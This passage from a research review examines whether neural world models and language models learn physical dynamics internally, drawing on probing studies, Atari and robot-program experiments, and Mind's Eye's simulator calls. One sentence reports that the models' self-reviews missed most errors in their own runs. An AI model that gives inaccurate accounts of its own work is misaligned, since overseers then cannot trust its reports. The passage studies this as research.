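Stiffness can't be read from a network that receives touch readings but doesn't have to predict them. It is much more readable in a network trained to predict those readings, even if the network never receives them as input. Stiffness affects the peak force on the finger but barely affects where the object goes, so keeping track of it doesn't help a network that predicts only the scene.

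How far ahead the networks predicted also mattered. In one set of vision-only networks, those trained to predict only the next step scored 0.30 on velocity, while those that also predicted 4 and 16 steps ahead scored 0.64. Velocity has little effect on the next frame but a large effect sixteen frames later.

Tan and colleagues also found that training can remove information that a probe could read before training. On recordings from a real robot, a probe recovered the current force from an untrained network with an $R^2$ of 0.91, because the force was among the inputs. A high probe score therefore may not result from training. After the network was trained to predict only the visual part of the scene, the score fell to −0.16, which is worse than always guessing the average. When force was also a training target, the score was 0.88.

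### Readable quantities that forecasts misuse

Tan and colleagues then tested whether the forecasts depended correctly on mass, drag and stiffness. Across many scenes, they measured how much a forecast changed with, say, the object's mass, and divided this by how much the true outcome changed. A ratio of 1 means that the forecast changes with mass as much as the true outcome does, and 0 means that it does not change with mass.

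For this test, the networks also received the object's position and velocity. One version was also trained on targets that directly determine the three hidden quantities. These targets raised the probe score for mass from 0.10 to 0.48, but raised the ratio for the effect of a push only from 0.05 to 0.23. The network's predictions of that effect did not become more accurate. On free glides, a probe could read drag from this network almost perfectly, yet the network predicted that objects with more drag would glide farther.

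The information about mass was usable, however. The researchers froze the same network and trained a new output stage to predict the difference a push makes instead of the future hidden representation. The ratio for mass reached 0.60, compared with 0.18 for an otherwise identical output stage trained on the old target. The error also fell by nearly half, but better use of mass can't be the main reason, because the error fell about as much for a network whose hidden states contained very little information about mass.

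Conversely, a network's forecasts can depend on a quantity that a probe can barely read. In a network without the additional targets, the probe score for drag was only 0.12 on stretches with contact, but forecasts of free glides shortened with drag almost exactly as they should, with a ratio of 1.04. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the two numbers come from different situations, and probes could read drag considerably better during glides.

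There is also a simple way for a forecast to depend on drag without a separate variable for it. During a glide, an object with speed $v$ travels

$$\frac{v\,(1-e^{-\gamma t})}{\gamma}$$

in time $t$. Over the 0.8 seconds of the longest forecast, an object with speed 0.60 and drag 1 travels 0.33 units, and so does one with speed 1.09 and drag 3. A network could store this distance and use it in its forecast. A linear probe couldn't recover the drag from it, because that would mean first dividing by the speed. The network would then have the right dependence on drag but no variable that corresponds to drag alone.

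### Two Atari games

In Tan's experiments, a quantity that could be read from the network sometimes had almost no effect on its forecasts, or had the wrong effect. An intervention can detect this only if the researcher measures the right change in the output.

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026), Xinyu Zhang studied two networks that learn to simulate Atari games. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) introduced the first, IRIS, which turns each image into a few tokens and uses a transformer to predict the tokens that follow. An agent can then practise in the predicted game instead of the real one. The second, DIAMOND, generates the next image by diffusion.

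In *Breakout*, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks, linear probes found the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND. They scored 0.58 and 0.57 for its vertical position. In *Pong*, which has a simpler screen, probes of both networks scored at least 0.95 for the ball's position. Probes also recovered the paddle and the points in *Breakout* almost perfectly, but so did a linear probe on the raw pixels. By the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, that wouldn't count as something the network had learned.

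The ball's position is more interesting because the probe on raw pixels couldn't find it. But a probe on IRIS's image tokenizer already scored 0.83, and the transformer, where a transition rule would have to be, added only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the transformer mainly models how the game changes over time, which probes trained on single frames can't properly test. Zhang didn't probe for the ball's velocity, and position without velocity isn't a full state.

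Zhang also shifted the hidden states in layer 5 of IRIS along the directions that the *Breakout* probes found. Larger shifts changed the predicted tokens more, with a correlation of 0.97. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the network uses the ball's position, but the evidence is weak. A larger shift in almost any direction would probably disturb the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The correlation also doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved to the place the altered hidden state implied.

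*Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (Liu and Chen, 2026) studies small networks that watch eight frames of moving objects, given as positions and other object data instead of pixels, and predict the next eight. The researchers removed the part of the hidden state that a probe linked to contact and measured how much the predictions around collisions got worse. As controls, they removed random directions and directions that belonged to the wrong label. The clearest effect was for contact during collisions. Predictions also got worse for objects hidden behind others, but removing the chosen directions didn't consistently do more harm than removing the control directions.

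### Balancing a pole without an accurate forecast

A network can also succeed at a physical task while its internal forecasts are poor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this with a definition close to the condition on the transition rule given earlier. Let $r$ turn a true state $s$ into the network's hidden state, let $f$ be the true transition rule, and let $\hat f$ be the rule the network has learned. They call the network faithful if, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

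$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s,a)),$$

and if no two different states produce the same hidden state. The second requirement rules out a network that treats every situation as the same.

To test the equation, the researchers gave each network the start of an episode and the later actions, and had it predict its own hidden states without the later observations. They compared those predictions with the hidden states the network computed from the actual observations, and report the agreement as an $R^2$ in percent. A separate probe tested whether the hidden states contained the physical state. Both checks are necessary, because when the researchers added noise to the transitions of a real simulator, probes still recovered its state perfectly but a controller that relied on the simulator did worse.

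Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained three models, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on simple tasks such as swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could swing up the pole from video even though their forecasts were inaccurate, with only 29.6 percent agreement after ten steps for TD-MPC2. They suggest that the networks that choose actions may make up for a poor model of the dynamics. LeWM had 96.7 percent agreement after ten steps but earned a reward of only 151 from video, against 757 when it received the true state instead. LeWM learns without any reward, and a separate planner then has to rely on its forecasts for the whole swing-up, which takes much longer than ten steps.

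The researchers claim in their abstract that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. That seems too strong for the version of LeWM that takes the true state as input. This version solved the cart-and-pole task, and its forecasts agreed with the later hidden states at 99.9 percent after 30 steps. By the paper's measures, it had learned the transition rule almost perfectly for this cart and pole. However, part of its training data came from the same kind of random actions as the test, and it might fail if gravity or the length of the pole changed, which the researchers didn't test.

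The same models were trained on both kinds of input, so the study also shows how video makes the task harder. Probes could usually recover positions well with either input, but they recovered velocities much less accurately from the models trained on video, which had to infer them from several images. Supplying the true velocities along with the images raised TD-MPC2's agreement after ten steps from 29.6 to 80.8 percent but didn't improve DreamerV3's.

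Missing velocities were only part of the problem. In another experiment, researchers gave LeWM the complete state but first scrambled the numbers with a fixed set of mathematical operations that lost no information. LeWM still solved the task after one layer of scrambling, but with two or three layers it failed and its forecasts became less accurate. The objective and the information in the input were the same each time, so the form of the data alone can determine whether a network learns a usable transition rule.

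## Simulation, recall and shortcuts in language models

Text is a less direct source of physics than video. A video shows where a ball is in every frame, while textbooks and forum posts seldom list positions but often give the finished formula. A language model can therefore answer many physics questions without tracking any object's motion.

### Three ways to reach 35.3 metres

Someone kicks a ball from level ground at 20 metres per second and an angle of 30 degrees. Ignoring air resistance, it lands 35.3 metres away. A language model could get this answer in three ways:

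- Recall: it has met the range formula $v^2\sin(2\theta)/g$ many times and fills in the numbers.
- Written steps: it writes that the ball rises at 10 metres per second and moves forward at 17.3, that it stays up for 2.04 seconds, and that it therefore travels 35.3 metres.
- Internal updating: its hidden states hold the ball's position and velocity, and its layers advance them until the ball reaches the ground.

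If the written steps are successive positions and velocities, the network also applies a transition rule, but unlike with internal updating, the intermediate states appear in the text, where anyone can read them.

Suppose a 3-metre wall stands 30 metres from the launch point. The range formula still gives 35.3 metres, but the ball is only 2.6 metres high when it reaches the wall, so it hits the wall. A researcher can also require an immediate answer, so that the model can't write out intermediate steps. A model that passes both tests still may not have updated the ball's state step by step, because another formula gives the ball's height at any distance directly. Researchers have to examine the model's hidden states to find out whether it did.

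### A model trained on robot programs

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer with 350 million parameters to write programs for a simulated robot. The robot moves on an 8×8 grid and has five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each of the 500,000 training examples contains five pairs of grids, which show the scene before and after a program runs, followed by the program. The examples don't include the grids from intermediate steps of the program. By the end of training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of new sets of grids.

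Knowing where the previous instructions have taken the robot helps in choosing the next one. Jin and Rinard ran each program as the network wrote it, and trained probes on the network's hidden states to predict the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faces, and whether an obstacle is in front of it. A linear probe averaged 63.2 percent accuracy, and a probe with two hidden layers averaged 82.3 percent. In the second half of training, probe accuracy rose along with the share of correct programs.

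A probe with hidden layers could compute the robot's position itself, though, even if the model's hidden states contain only a list of the instructions so far. To control for this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and the hidden states but changed what the instructions mean, ran the programs again, and trained new probes to predict where the robot now went. Say the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move". The robot ends up one square to the east under the real meanings, and one square to the west if left and right are swapped. A probe that only follows a stored list of instructions should learn either version about equally well.

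| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five instructions reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe scored lower when the instructions' meanings were changed, which is evidence that the hidden states contain more than a list of instructions. But the most flexible probe still scored 76.1 percent in a world we would not expect the network to represent, so much of its original score could come from computation in the probe rather than in the network. Swapping left and right is also a mild change, because the new path is a mirror image of the old one unless an obstacle gets in the way, and a probe can convert one into the other.

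The control also does not rule out another explanation, that the hidden states store the robot's destination. The network's input includes the "after" grids, which show where the robot has to end up under the real meanings. A stored destination would help a probe with the last few real positions but not with the invented ones.

Jin and Rinard also probed for states that the program hadn't reached yet. Two instructions ahead, their best probe scored 77.3 percent, against 75.6 for a baseline that repeated the robot's true current state. One instruction ahead, the baseline did better, at 83.9 percent against 79.2. The researchers take the two-instruction result as a sign that the network represents what it is about to write. The margin is small, although the probe's task was harder because it also had to infer the current state.

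The experiments didn't test whether changing the hidden states would also change the program. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard acknowledges that they can't show whether the network uses its internal model to solve the puzzles.

### Continuing a list of positions

Jin and Rinard's network learned only one task. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, studied Qwen3-14B, a general language model with 14 billion parameters, without training it further. They simulated three masses in a line, joined by two springs, and gave the model the masses' positions at 32 to 512 successive time steps. The model then had to predict the third mass's position for the next 32 steps. Its predictions were more accurate when the prompt covered more time steps.

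The researchers compared every entry of the model's hidden state just before each forecast with the kinetic, potential and total energy of the masses. Some entries correlated with these energies, even though the prompt contains only positions. The correlations were strongest in the middle layers and grew with the length of the history.

Song and colleagues then estimated how much each entry contributed to the forecast. They multiplied each entry's value by a gradient, which measures how much a small change in the entry would affect the probability of the digits. In successful forecasts, entries that correlated more with energy tended to contribute more. Entries that correlated with position or velocity showed no such pattern. The researchers didn't test these estimates by changing the hidden states, because they thought it was unclear how to build a direction that steers a model along a physical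 quantity.

The task may be easier than it looks. At every forecast step, the model received the true positions of the first two masses. Nothing anchors the chain, so its total momentum stays constant and its centre of mass moves at a steady speed:

$$m_1x_1 + m_2x_2 + m_3x_3 = a + bt.$$

If three equal masses have their centre of mass at rest at zero, and the first two are at −1.2 and 0.1, the third must be at 1.1. The model isn't given the masses, but it could fit the coefficients of this relation to the history and then compute the third position without using the springs, the velocities or the energy. A longer history would improve that fit too. Having the model forecast all three positions would rule out this shortcut.

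The result for total energy has a further problem. Total energy doesn't change during a run, so the 20 successful runs in the analysis gave only 20 values. A hidden state has thousands of entries, and some of them will correlate well with almost any 20 numbers. Random numbers of similar size correlated much less, but that comparison is fair only if each random number also stayed fixed for a whole run. Kinetic and potential energy do change during a run, so the correlations with them are better evidence.

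Song and colleagues found weaker correlations with kinetic and potential energy in failed forecasts. But most of the failed forecasts had collapsed to a nearly constant number, so the comparison is between a model that was forecasting and one that had more or less stopped.

### A shirt number in a physics problem

Suppose the question about the kicked ball adds that the player's shirt number is 35. A physics engine has no field for shirt numbers, so its answer can't depend on one. A language model processes the number with the rest of the question, so the number could affect its answer.

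Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, tested how much such details matter. They wrote 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ in one detail. A computer algebra program verified that the detail can't affect the answer. They measured the probability a model assigns to the correct answer for each version, and called the model sensitive to a family if that probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65 from the base version to at least one of the other three.

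Of 140 families, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was sensitive to 70 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 32. Only 25 families affected both models. An irrelevant quantity such as a wall temperature affected Qwen in 34 percent of cases, and one in the same units as the answer affected it in 53 percent.

The model's answer often stays the same even when its probability changes. In one family of prompts, Qwen calculates the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram object moving at 6 metres per second, and each prompt also mentions the laboratory's floor area. Qwen correctly answers 36 joules every time, but the probability of that answer falls by a factor of 2.8 as the floor area increases from 10 to 80 square metres.

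The largest effects come from numbers close to the correct answer. In one problem, the torque on a wrench is 6.928 newton-metres, and the prompt mentions an unrelated wrench with a torque of 6.9. This mention reduced Qwen's probability for the correct answer by a factor of more than 20,000, but the probability was only about $10^{-20}$ to begin with. It may have been so low partly because the test scored the text "6.928 N*m", whereas Qwen writes the unit as "N.m".

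The wrong answers are more revealing than the probabilities. The force on the wrench is 20 newtons, at a distance of 0.4 metres and an angle of 60 degrees, so the torque is $0.4 \times 20 \times \sin 60°$. Llama answers 8 in all four versions, which is the product without the sine. In another problem, a 2-kilogram object moves at 3 metres per second around a circle with a radius of 1 metre, so the force is $mv^2/r$, or 18 newtons. Qwen answers 6 every time, which is $mv/r$. Both mistakes look like the result of an incompletely recalled formula. A model that simulated the circular motion step by step seems unlikely to make the second one.

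Mishra and colleagues also traced much of the effect to one attention head in layer 16 of Qwen. They switched off four heads in that layer in 20 families where distractors in matching units had strong effects. The drop in probability disappeared and usually reversed, so that the probability was higher with the distractor than without it. One head accounted for almost all of this change. Accuracy on 40 other families stayed about the same, at 71 percent compared with 70. The distractor therefore seems to influence the output through a part of the network that the calculation doesn't depend on much. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama.

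Sensitivity to a shirt number shows that a model's answer doesn't come from an internal simulator alone. The model could still have a simulator, because the number could interfere after the simulator has run. These are small open models answering without written steps, and larger models that reason in writing first may well be less sensitive.

### The same kick under other laws

In a world where force equals mass times velocity, the ball would stop moving forward as soon as it left the player's foot. Zhang included this world in the test of Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini described earlier. Each model received 12 everyday observations, such as that a block moves at full speed the instant someone starts to pull it. The model then had to infer the rules, restate them in a usable form, make predictions and review its own work. Each stage took place in a new session, with only the text of earlier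 stages carried over.

Six of the 15 runs passed. Another three, all by GPT-5.5, failed only on how well the rules were organised. Judged on content alone, nine runs passed: all five by GPT-5.5, three by Claude and one by Gemini. In its other four runs, Gemini read ordinary physics into the observations. Six runs also passed in a world based on Aristotle's mechanics, where heavier things fall faster and a cart stops once nobody pushes it.

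In the hardest world, which no run passed, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 percent per second. Of the models' 60 numerical predictions there, 23 had the wrong size, usually because the model had assumed that energy shrinks at that rate. For example, a weight on a spring that swings 10 centimetres at first should swing 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds. Under the mistaken assumption, it would still swing about 6 centimetres, because energy is proportional to the square of the swing.

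These models can sometimes apply a law that contradicts almost everything they read in training, at least when they write the law down first. The test doesn't show what happens in their hidden states. Asking the models wouldn't help much, because when a run contained an error, the model's review reported no error at least two thirds of the time.

### Rewards from physics checks

The question from 2022 was what a model learns if it has a simulator only during training. Jin and Rinard's experiment is a small example, in which a simulator ran every robot program to produce the "after" grids and the network later wrote programs without the simulator. *Sim2Reason* uses a physics engine's outcomes in a similar way. Other projects give the model more information during training.

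In *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward a language model for solutions that obey physical laws. They want to prevent "modeling drift", in which the model quietly changes the problem. In their example, a ball slides along a horizontal rail and then down a curve into an electric field. The model assumes that the rail's ends are at different heights, gets a negative value for a squared speed, and then sets the electric field to zero to remove the contradiction.

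During training, the model writes down the objects, constraints and equations, then a solution in pseudocode. A second, smaller model translates the pseudocode into Python. A checker then runs the program and tests whether it respects the relevant laws, whether its steps agree with its final answer, and whether the answer changes correctly when the inputs change. For the kicked ball, doubling the speed should quadruple the distance to 141 metres. The checker uses a library of 147 templates for physical laws, which does much less than a physics engine. The reward combines the share of tests passed, how closely the model's description matches a reference, and whether the final answer is correct.

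After training, the model works without the checker. Yang and colleagues report gains of up to 12.2 points on one physics benchmark and 5.2 on another. The model also improved on olympiad physics, problems from a different source and competition mathematics. The physics problems are new but use familiar laws, so they don't test whether the model could handle a changed law. The gain in mathematics suggests that the model partly learned something more general than physics, such as reading a problem carefully. Since the model writes out its equations and calculation, higher scores don't imply that it now does any of the physics in its hidden states.

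### Models trained on program traces

A simulator can also give a model every intermediate quantity. The closest large-scale example is Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters trained partly on records of Python programs as they ran (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025, *CWM*). According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), these records cover more than 120 million functions, 21,000 executable code repositories and 262,000 solutions to programming contests.

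Each record alternates between the line that Python executes and the values of the variables afterwards. As *Debugging code world models* (2026) explains, the model learns to predict both, so it acts as a simulator of the program. A short program for the kicked ball, with a time step of 0.1 seconds, would begin like this:

| Executed line | What changes |
|---|---|
| `vy = vy - 9.81 * dt` | `vy` becomes 9.019 |
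| `x = x + vx * dt` | `x` becomes 1.732 |
| `y = y + vy * dt` | `y` becomes 0.902 |

This is the update rule of a physics engine, with the state visible. At a time step of 0.01 seconds, the flight takes about 200 updates, or 800 lines if each update also includes a check for the ground. At perhaps 30 tokens per line, that is 24,000 tokens, well within the model's limit of 131,000.

Such a model learns how Python works, and the physics stays in the program it is given. In principle, it should therefore handle changed laws easily. If a programmer replaces 9.81 with 1.62, the gravity of the Moon, the ball should land 214 metres away. The model can work this out without learning new physics, as long as it follows the program instead of using familiar numbers. Adding new objects means adding new variables to the program.

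Longer simulations are riskier, even though *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* describes Code World Model as reliable at predicting execution line by line. They involve hundreds of decimal multiplications, and one wrong digit affects every later state.

The same paper introduces models that respond to the commands of a debugger, the tool programmers use to pause a program and inspect it. Given a breakpoint, such a model predicts the state at a later line without writing out everything in between. A breakpoint at the moment the kicked ball lands would be a good test, because the model has to find a shortcut or do the updates internally. If it makes far more errors than it does line by line, its line-by-line accuracy depends mostly on writing out the intermediate states.

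A correct trace also doesn't show what the hidden states contain. *Debugging code world models* describes a trace format in which two dots stand for any variable that hasn't changed, so the model has to retrieve the variable's value from earlier text when a later line needs it. Researchers could train probes like Jin and Rinard's at those points to test whether the hidden states still encode the value.

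### Models trained to predict text environments

Text can also describe physics, as when a text game reports that the apple in the microwave is now hot. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simulate such text environments. They recorded GPT-4o acting in each environment, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the environment's response to each action. They used 40,000 recorded episodes for each of the smaller environments and 70,000 for an online shop.

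The table compares the fine-tuned Qwen model with the best of seven larger models that received only three examples in the prompt. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the environment's response exactly. The last column covers longer episodes, in which various AI agents chose actions inside the learned environment and the researchers then replayed those actions in the real one. A ratio of 1 means the replayed actions succeeded as often as actions the agents chose in the real environment.

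| Environment | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Replay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (simple science) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

A seven-billion-parameter model trained on an environment predicts it much better than a larger model that relies on general knowledge. The trained model also transfers to new scenes. Agents did about as well in the model's simulation of ALFWorld as in ALFWorld itself, even when the rooms had a new layout or were of a type absent from the training data.

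The learned environment transfers less well to unfamiliar behaviour. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent than the one in the training data, solved every TextWorld task inside the learned environment, but only 69 percent of those solutions worked in the real game. On SciWorld, training on episodes from four different agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. A falling-ball network that has seen only short drops likewise transfers less well to long ones.

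WebShop has a low ratio because the model can't predict what a search will return. When Li and colleagues started GPT-4o's episodes with real search results, the ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. A physical simulation would also need to be given facts that physical laws don't determine, such as the contents of a closed box.

The researchers also trained some agents to predict the environment before training them to act in it. These agents were more successful in both ALFWorld and SciWorld, so they learned something useful from the prediction training. Li and colleagues say that their models maintain a coherent latent state, but they infer this from the models' behaviour rather than their hidden states. None of these tests changed the environment's rules. If microwaves cooled food, for example, the model might well still report that a microwaved apple was hot.

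### Comparing learning and calling at equal cost

None of these studies compares learning a simulator with calling one at equal cost, so the other half of the 2022 question, whether calling is much more efficient, is still open. A rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Let $T$ be the cost of training and $q$ the cost of answering one question. Learning becomes cheaper than calling after

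$$n = \frac{T_{\text{learn}} - T_{\text{call}}}{q_{\text{call}} - q_{\text{learn}}}$$

questions, as long as each learned answer costs less than a call.

Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one. Suppose that learning the physics takes a billion more training tokens than learning to write scene files, that a scene file takes 300 tokens, and that a direct answer takes 10. The extra training costs as much as generating 3 billion tokens, and each question saves 290, so learning pays off after about 10 million questions. A popular product could reach that number quickly. But if the model has to write out a state for every tenth of a second of a five-second scene, each answer takes about 500 tokens. That is more than the scene file, so learning never pays off. (This ignores the engine's own running time, which is short for a few simple objects.)

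These numbers are guesses, and they assume that both methods are equally accurate. An experiment would have to measure accuracy and cost together. It could start from one language model and one physics engine, and spend the same amount of computation on each of these versions:

1. One learns to write scene files and calls the engine at test time.
2. One trains on the engine's final answers only.
3. One trains on complete traces and writes out the states at test time.
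4. One trains on the same traces but has to answer immediately.

The engine should use a value for gravity that no textbook mentions, such as 8.3 metres per second squared. The kicked ball then lands 41.7 metres away, so a model that answers 35.3 metres is recalling ordinary physics instead of using what it learned from the engine.

The test questions should include shapes and masses outside the training range, scenes several times longer than those in training, and values of gravity stated in the question. The version that calls the engine only has to change one number in the scene file to handle a new value of gravity. For the other versions, a new value shows whether they learned a rule that takes gravity as an input or only the motion under one value.

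Another useful test would be to switch off the engine for the version that calls it. If that version then does no better than the original language model, it has learned little physics from writing scene files. If it does much better, it has learned some physics as a side effect, and its scene files no longer show all the physics it can use.

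## What calling an external simulator makes readable

People can read a physics engine's code, inputs and outputs. But when a language model calls the engine, a language model also writes the scene file and interprets the result, and people can't read that writing and interpreting in the same way. How much the call reveals depends largely on those two steps.

### Two baseballs in Mind's Eye

In the baseball question from *Mind's Eye*, balls X and Y start from rest at the same height, and X is heavier. Which one falls faster? GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, answered that the heavier ball does, because more mass means more gravity. Liu and colleagues send the question through a pipeline instead:

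1. A separate language model with 1.5 billion parameters turns the question into a scene file. The question gives no numbers, so the model writes a mass of 10 for X and 1 for Y, which is how its training files express "greater". In the last line it names the type of scene and the property the question is about, here acceleration.
2. MuJoCo runs the scene while a small program records the balls' velocity, acceleration and energy.
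3. The program picks out the property named in the last line and fills in a template. This produces the hint that X and Y have the same acceleration.
4. The program adds the hint to the original question and passes both to GPT-3.
5. GPT-3 answers that both balls land at the same time.

If the balls start 20 metres up, an inspector can see the following:

| Stage | Readable | Not readable |
|---|---|---|
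| Writing the scene file | Two balls at the same height, masses 10 and 1, no air, "acceleration" | How the first model got from the question to these entries |
| Running the engine | Every rule, and both balls landing after 2.02 seconds at 19.8 metres per second | Nothing |
| Writing the hint | The template and the chosen property | Nothing |
| Answering | GPT-3's text | Whether GPT-3 relied on the hint |

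Anyone who reads the scene file can see that the pipeline simulated the balls in a vacuum, an assumption that isn't visible in the answer alone. The question doesn't mention air, and MuJoCo leaves air out unless the file gives it a density. In air, a baseball twice as heavy as a normal one but the same size would land about two hundredths of a second earlier from this height. So GPT-3's first answer was correct for real baseballs, though its reason was wrong.

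Reading the file correctly takes some background knowledge, though. The mass of 10 only means "heavier" and isn't the model's estimate of a baseball's weight in kilograms. The quantity named in the last line also matters. If the first model had written "energy" there, the hint would have been that X has more kinetic energy than Y, which is true (about 1,960 joules against 196) but could easily have led GPT-3 back to the wrong answer.

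### What the UTOPIA scores measure

Liu and colleagues tested the pipeline on UTOPIA, a benchmark they built from 39 tasks with 100 questions each. The tasks cover motion, friction, free fall, projectiles, collisions and slopes. The questions compare two objects without using numbers, like the baseball question, so a model can't succeed by putting figures into a formula. In the table, "few-shot" prompts contained five solved examples and "zero-shot" prompts contained none. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

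| Model | Zero-shot, alone | Zero-shot, with engine | Few-shot, alone | Few-shot, with engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion parameters | 15.1% | 29.8% | 36.4% | 46.7% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 24.0% | 51.9% | 38.2% | 84.2% |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 50.3% | 84.3% | 68.6% | 99.1% |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 27.9 and 46.0 points, which are for the larger GPT-3. The average gains across six models of different sizes were 18.4 and 34.2 points.

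The claim about models 100 times smaller comes from comparing the small GPT-3 that uses the engine to the large one that doesn't. The small one scores higher, but neither zero-shot score is good. Guessing among "X", "Y" and "the same" would get about a third of such questions right. The small model also needs the 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes the scene files, so the whole system is about 60 times smaller than the large GPT-3, not 100. The result is also from 2022, and current models are much better at physics than the ones tested.

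MuJoCo also generated the benchmark's correct answers, so a system that calls MuJoCo can get the right answer if it describes the scene correctly and uses the result. The scores with the engine therefore mostly measure how well the two language models do those two steps, which are the parts of the system an inspector can't read.

### Models that write the simulator

In *Mind's Eye*, people wrote the rules and a model wrote only the scene. Language models can now write the rules as well. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes systems in which a language model predicts what happens next from those in which it writes a program to do so. An early example of the second kind, *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), introduced a benchmark of 18 environments that a model has to reproduce in Python from a description and some recorded behaviour. In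 *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, a language model turns the rules of a board or card game into Python functions that list the legal moves, update the position and detect the end of the game. A planning program then uses these functions to search for good moves, which avoids the illegal moves that language models often make when they pick moves directly.

For the two baseballs, such a program would contain a line like `v = v - g * dt`. A model that shared GPT-3's misconception might write `v = v - g * m * dt`, which would make the heavier ball fall faster. An inspector could see the mistake in that line. Letting the model write the rules therefore makes more of its physics visible, but the rules are less reliable than MuJoCo's, which would not contain this mistake. *Code2Worlds* describes "physical hallucinations" in moving 3D scenes when a model writes the code without feedback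 from the result.

*Code World Model* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2026), which is unrelated to Meta's language model of the same name, divides the work differently. A coding agent writes and revises a program that stores the state of a game-like world and updates positions, collisions and rules. A second program roughly sketches each moment in simple shapes, and a video model turns the sketches into realistic video. In a fight, for example, the code uses the distance and the weapon's range to determine whether a blow lands, and the video model determines what it looks like.

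The video model also supplies small-scale motion and physical interaction, which the sketch leaves out. If the two baseballs fell in such a world, the code could determine when and where they land, but how they bounce and roll might come from the video model, where nobody can read it. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an existing video model on five hours of footage from the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The fine-tuned model followed the sketches well in their examples, but they call this evidence preliminary.

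In another arrangement, people can read the rules but not the computation that applies them. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) had one language model write hypotheses in plain English about a text game in which, for example, water makes a seed grow. A second model received these hypotheses in its prompt and predicted what would happen next. The system tended to keep hypotheses that made the second model's predictions more accurate. This is good evidence that the hypotheses affect the predictions, but the second model may not apply them the way a person would.

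### The argument for calling

The link that the 2022 discussion drew between efficiency and interpretability rests on roughly four steps:

1. Calling a simulator is cheaper than learning to do without it.
2. So training will leave the physics in the simulator.
3. So no second, hidden physics in the network guides the answer.
4. So the call shows what the model takes the scene to be.

If all four steps hold, people don't have to solve ontology identification for physics, because the engine's quantities already have names. But each step has a problem.

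### Hand-written parts in trained systems

Step 1 goes against the trend towards end-to-end training. Networks trained end to end replaced most of the expert-designed components once used in speech recognition and machine translation. The same could happen in physics, although the end-to-end physics models of 2022 were far less capable than MuJoCo.

The comparison with translation is imperfect because nobody has ever written down complete rules for translating French, so the hand-written part was always the weak point, whereas the rules for a falling ball fit on one line. Arithmetic is probably a closer parallel, and there the trend has been towards calling external tools. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies several mathematics models that learned through reinforcement learning when to write and run Python code mid-solution. Training a model end to end on results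 can therefore teach it to call a tool.

Running an engine also takes little computing power. Liu and colleagues simulated 100 two-second collisions in 0.67 seconds on a single graphics card. As an alternative to calling the engine, they fine-tuned PaLM, a Google language model with 62 billion parameters, on one type of scene at a time. Each round took about 25 minutes on 64 specialised chips. After training on the motion scene, PaLM answered 70 percent of the motion questions correctly but only about a quarter of the projectile questions. With the engine and no fine-tuning, it did well on all six types of scene. The comparison somewhat unfairly favours calling the engine, because the model that writes the scene files had trained on templates for every type of scene.

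The advantage shrinks when no suitable engine exists. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), agents that write their own simulators often use a lot of computation to repeatedly rewrite and query them. Chen and colleagues chose a video model over a conventional 3D engine because an engine is only as realistic as its assets and simulation rules. Since no one has compared the two approaches using equal computation, step 1 is plausible for rigid objects and doubtful for mud, cloth or crowds.

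### A ball that doesn't bounce

Even if calling an engine is easier than simulating physics internally, a model may have learned physics before it ever called one. Language models usually train on text first and learn to use tools later, and the later training doesn't make them forget what they learned. InstructGPT got 68.6 percent on UTOPIA without the engine, so the network already contained a good part of the physics. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, had several models answer questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge both from memory and with tools. GPT-4o was right both ways on 74.2 percent of them.

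What step 2 can reasonably claim is more modest. If the engine already gives the right result, further training has little reason to improve the model's own physics. But this assumes that the engine is right about the world. One participant in the discussion gave the example of a robot that watches an object fall. The engine predicts a vigorous bounce and the object splats. The simplest repair is a small network that learns to correct the engine from experience:

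$$\hat y = E(s) + C(s, E(s)).$$

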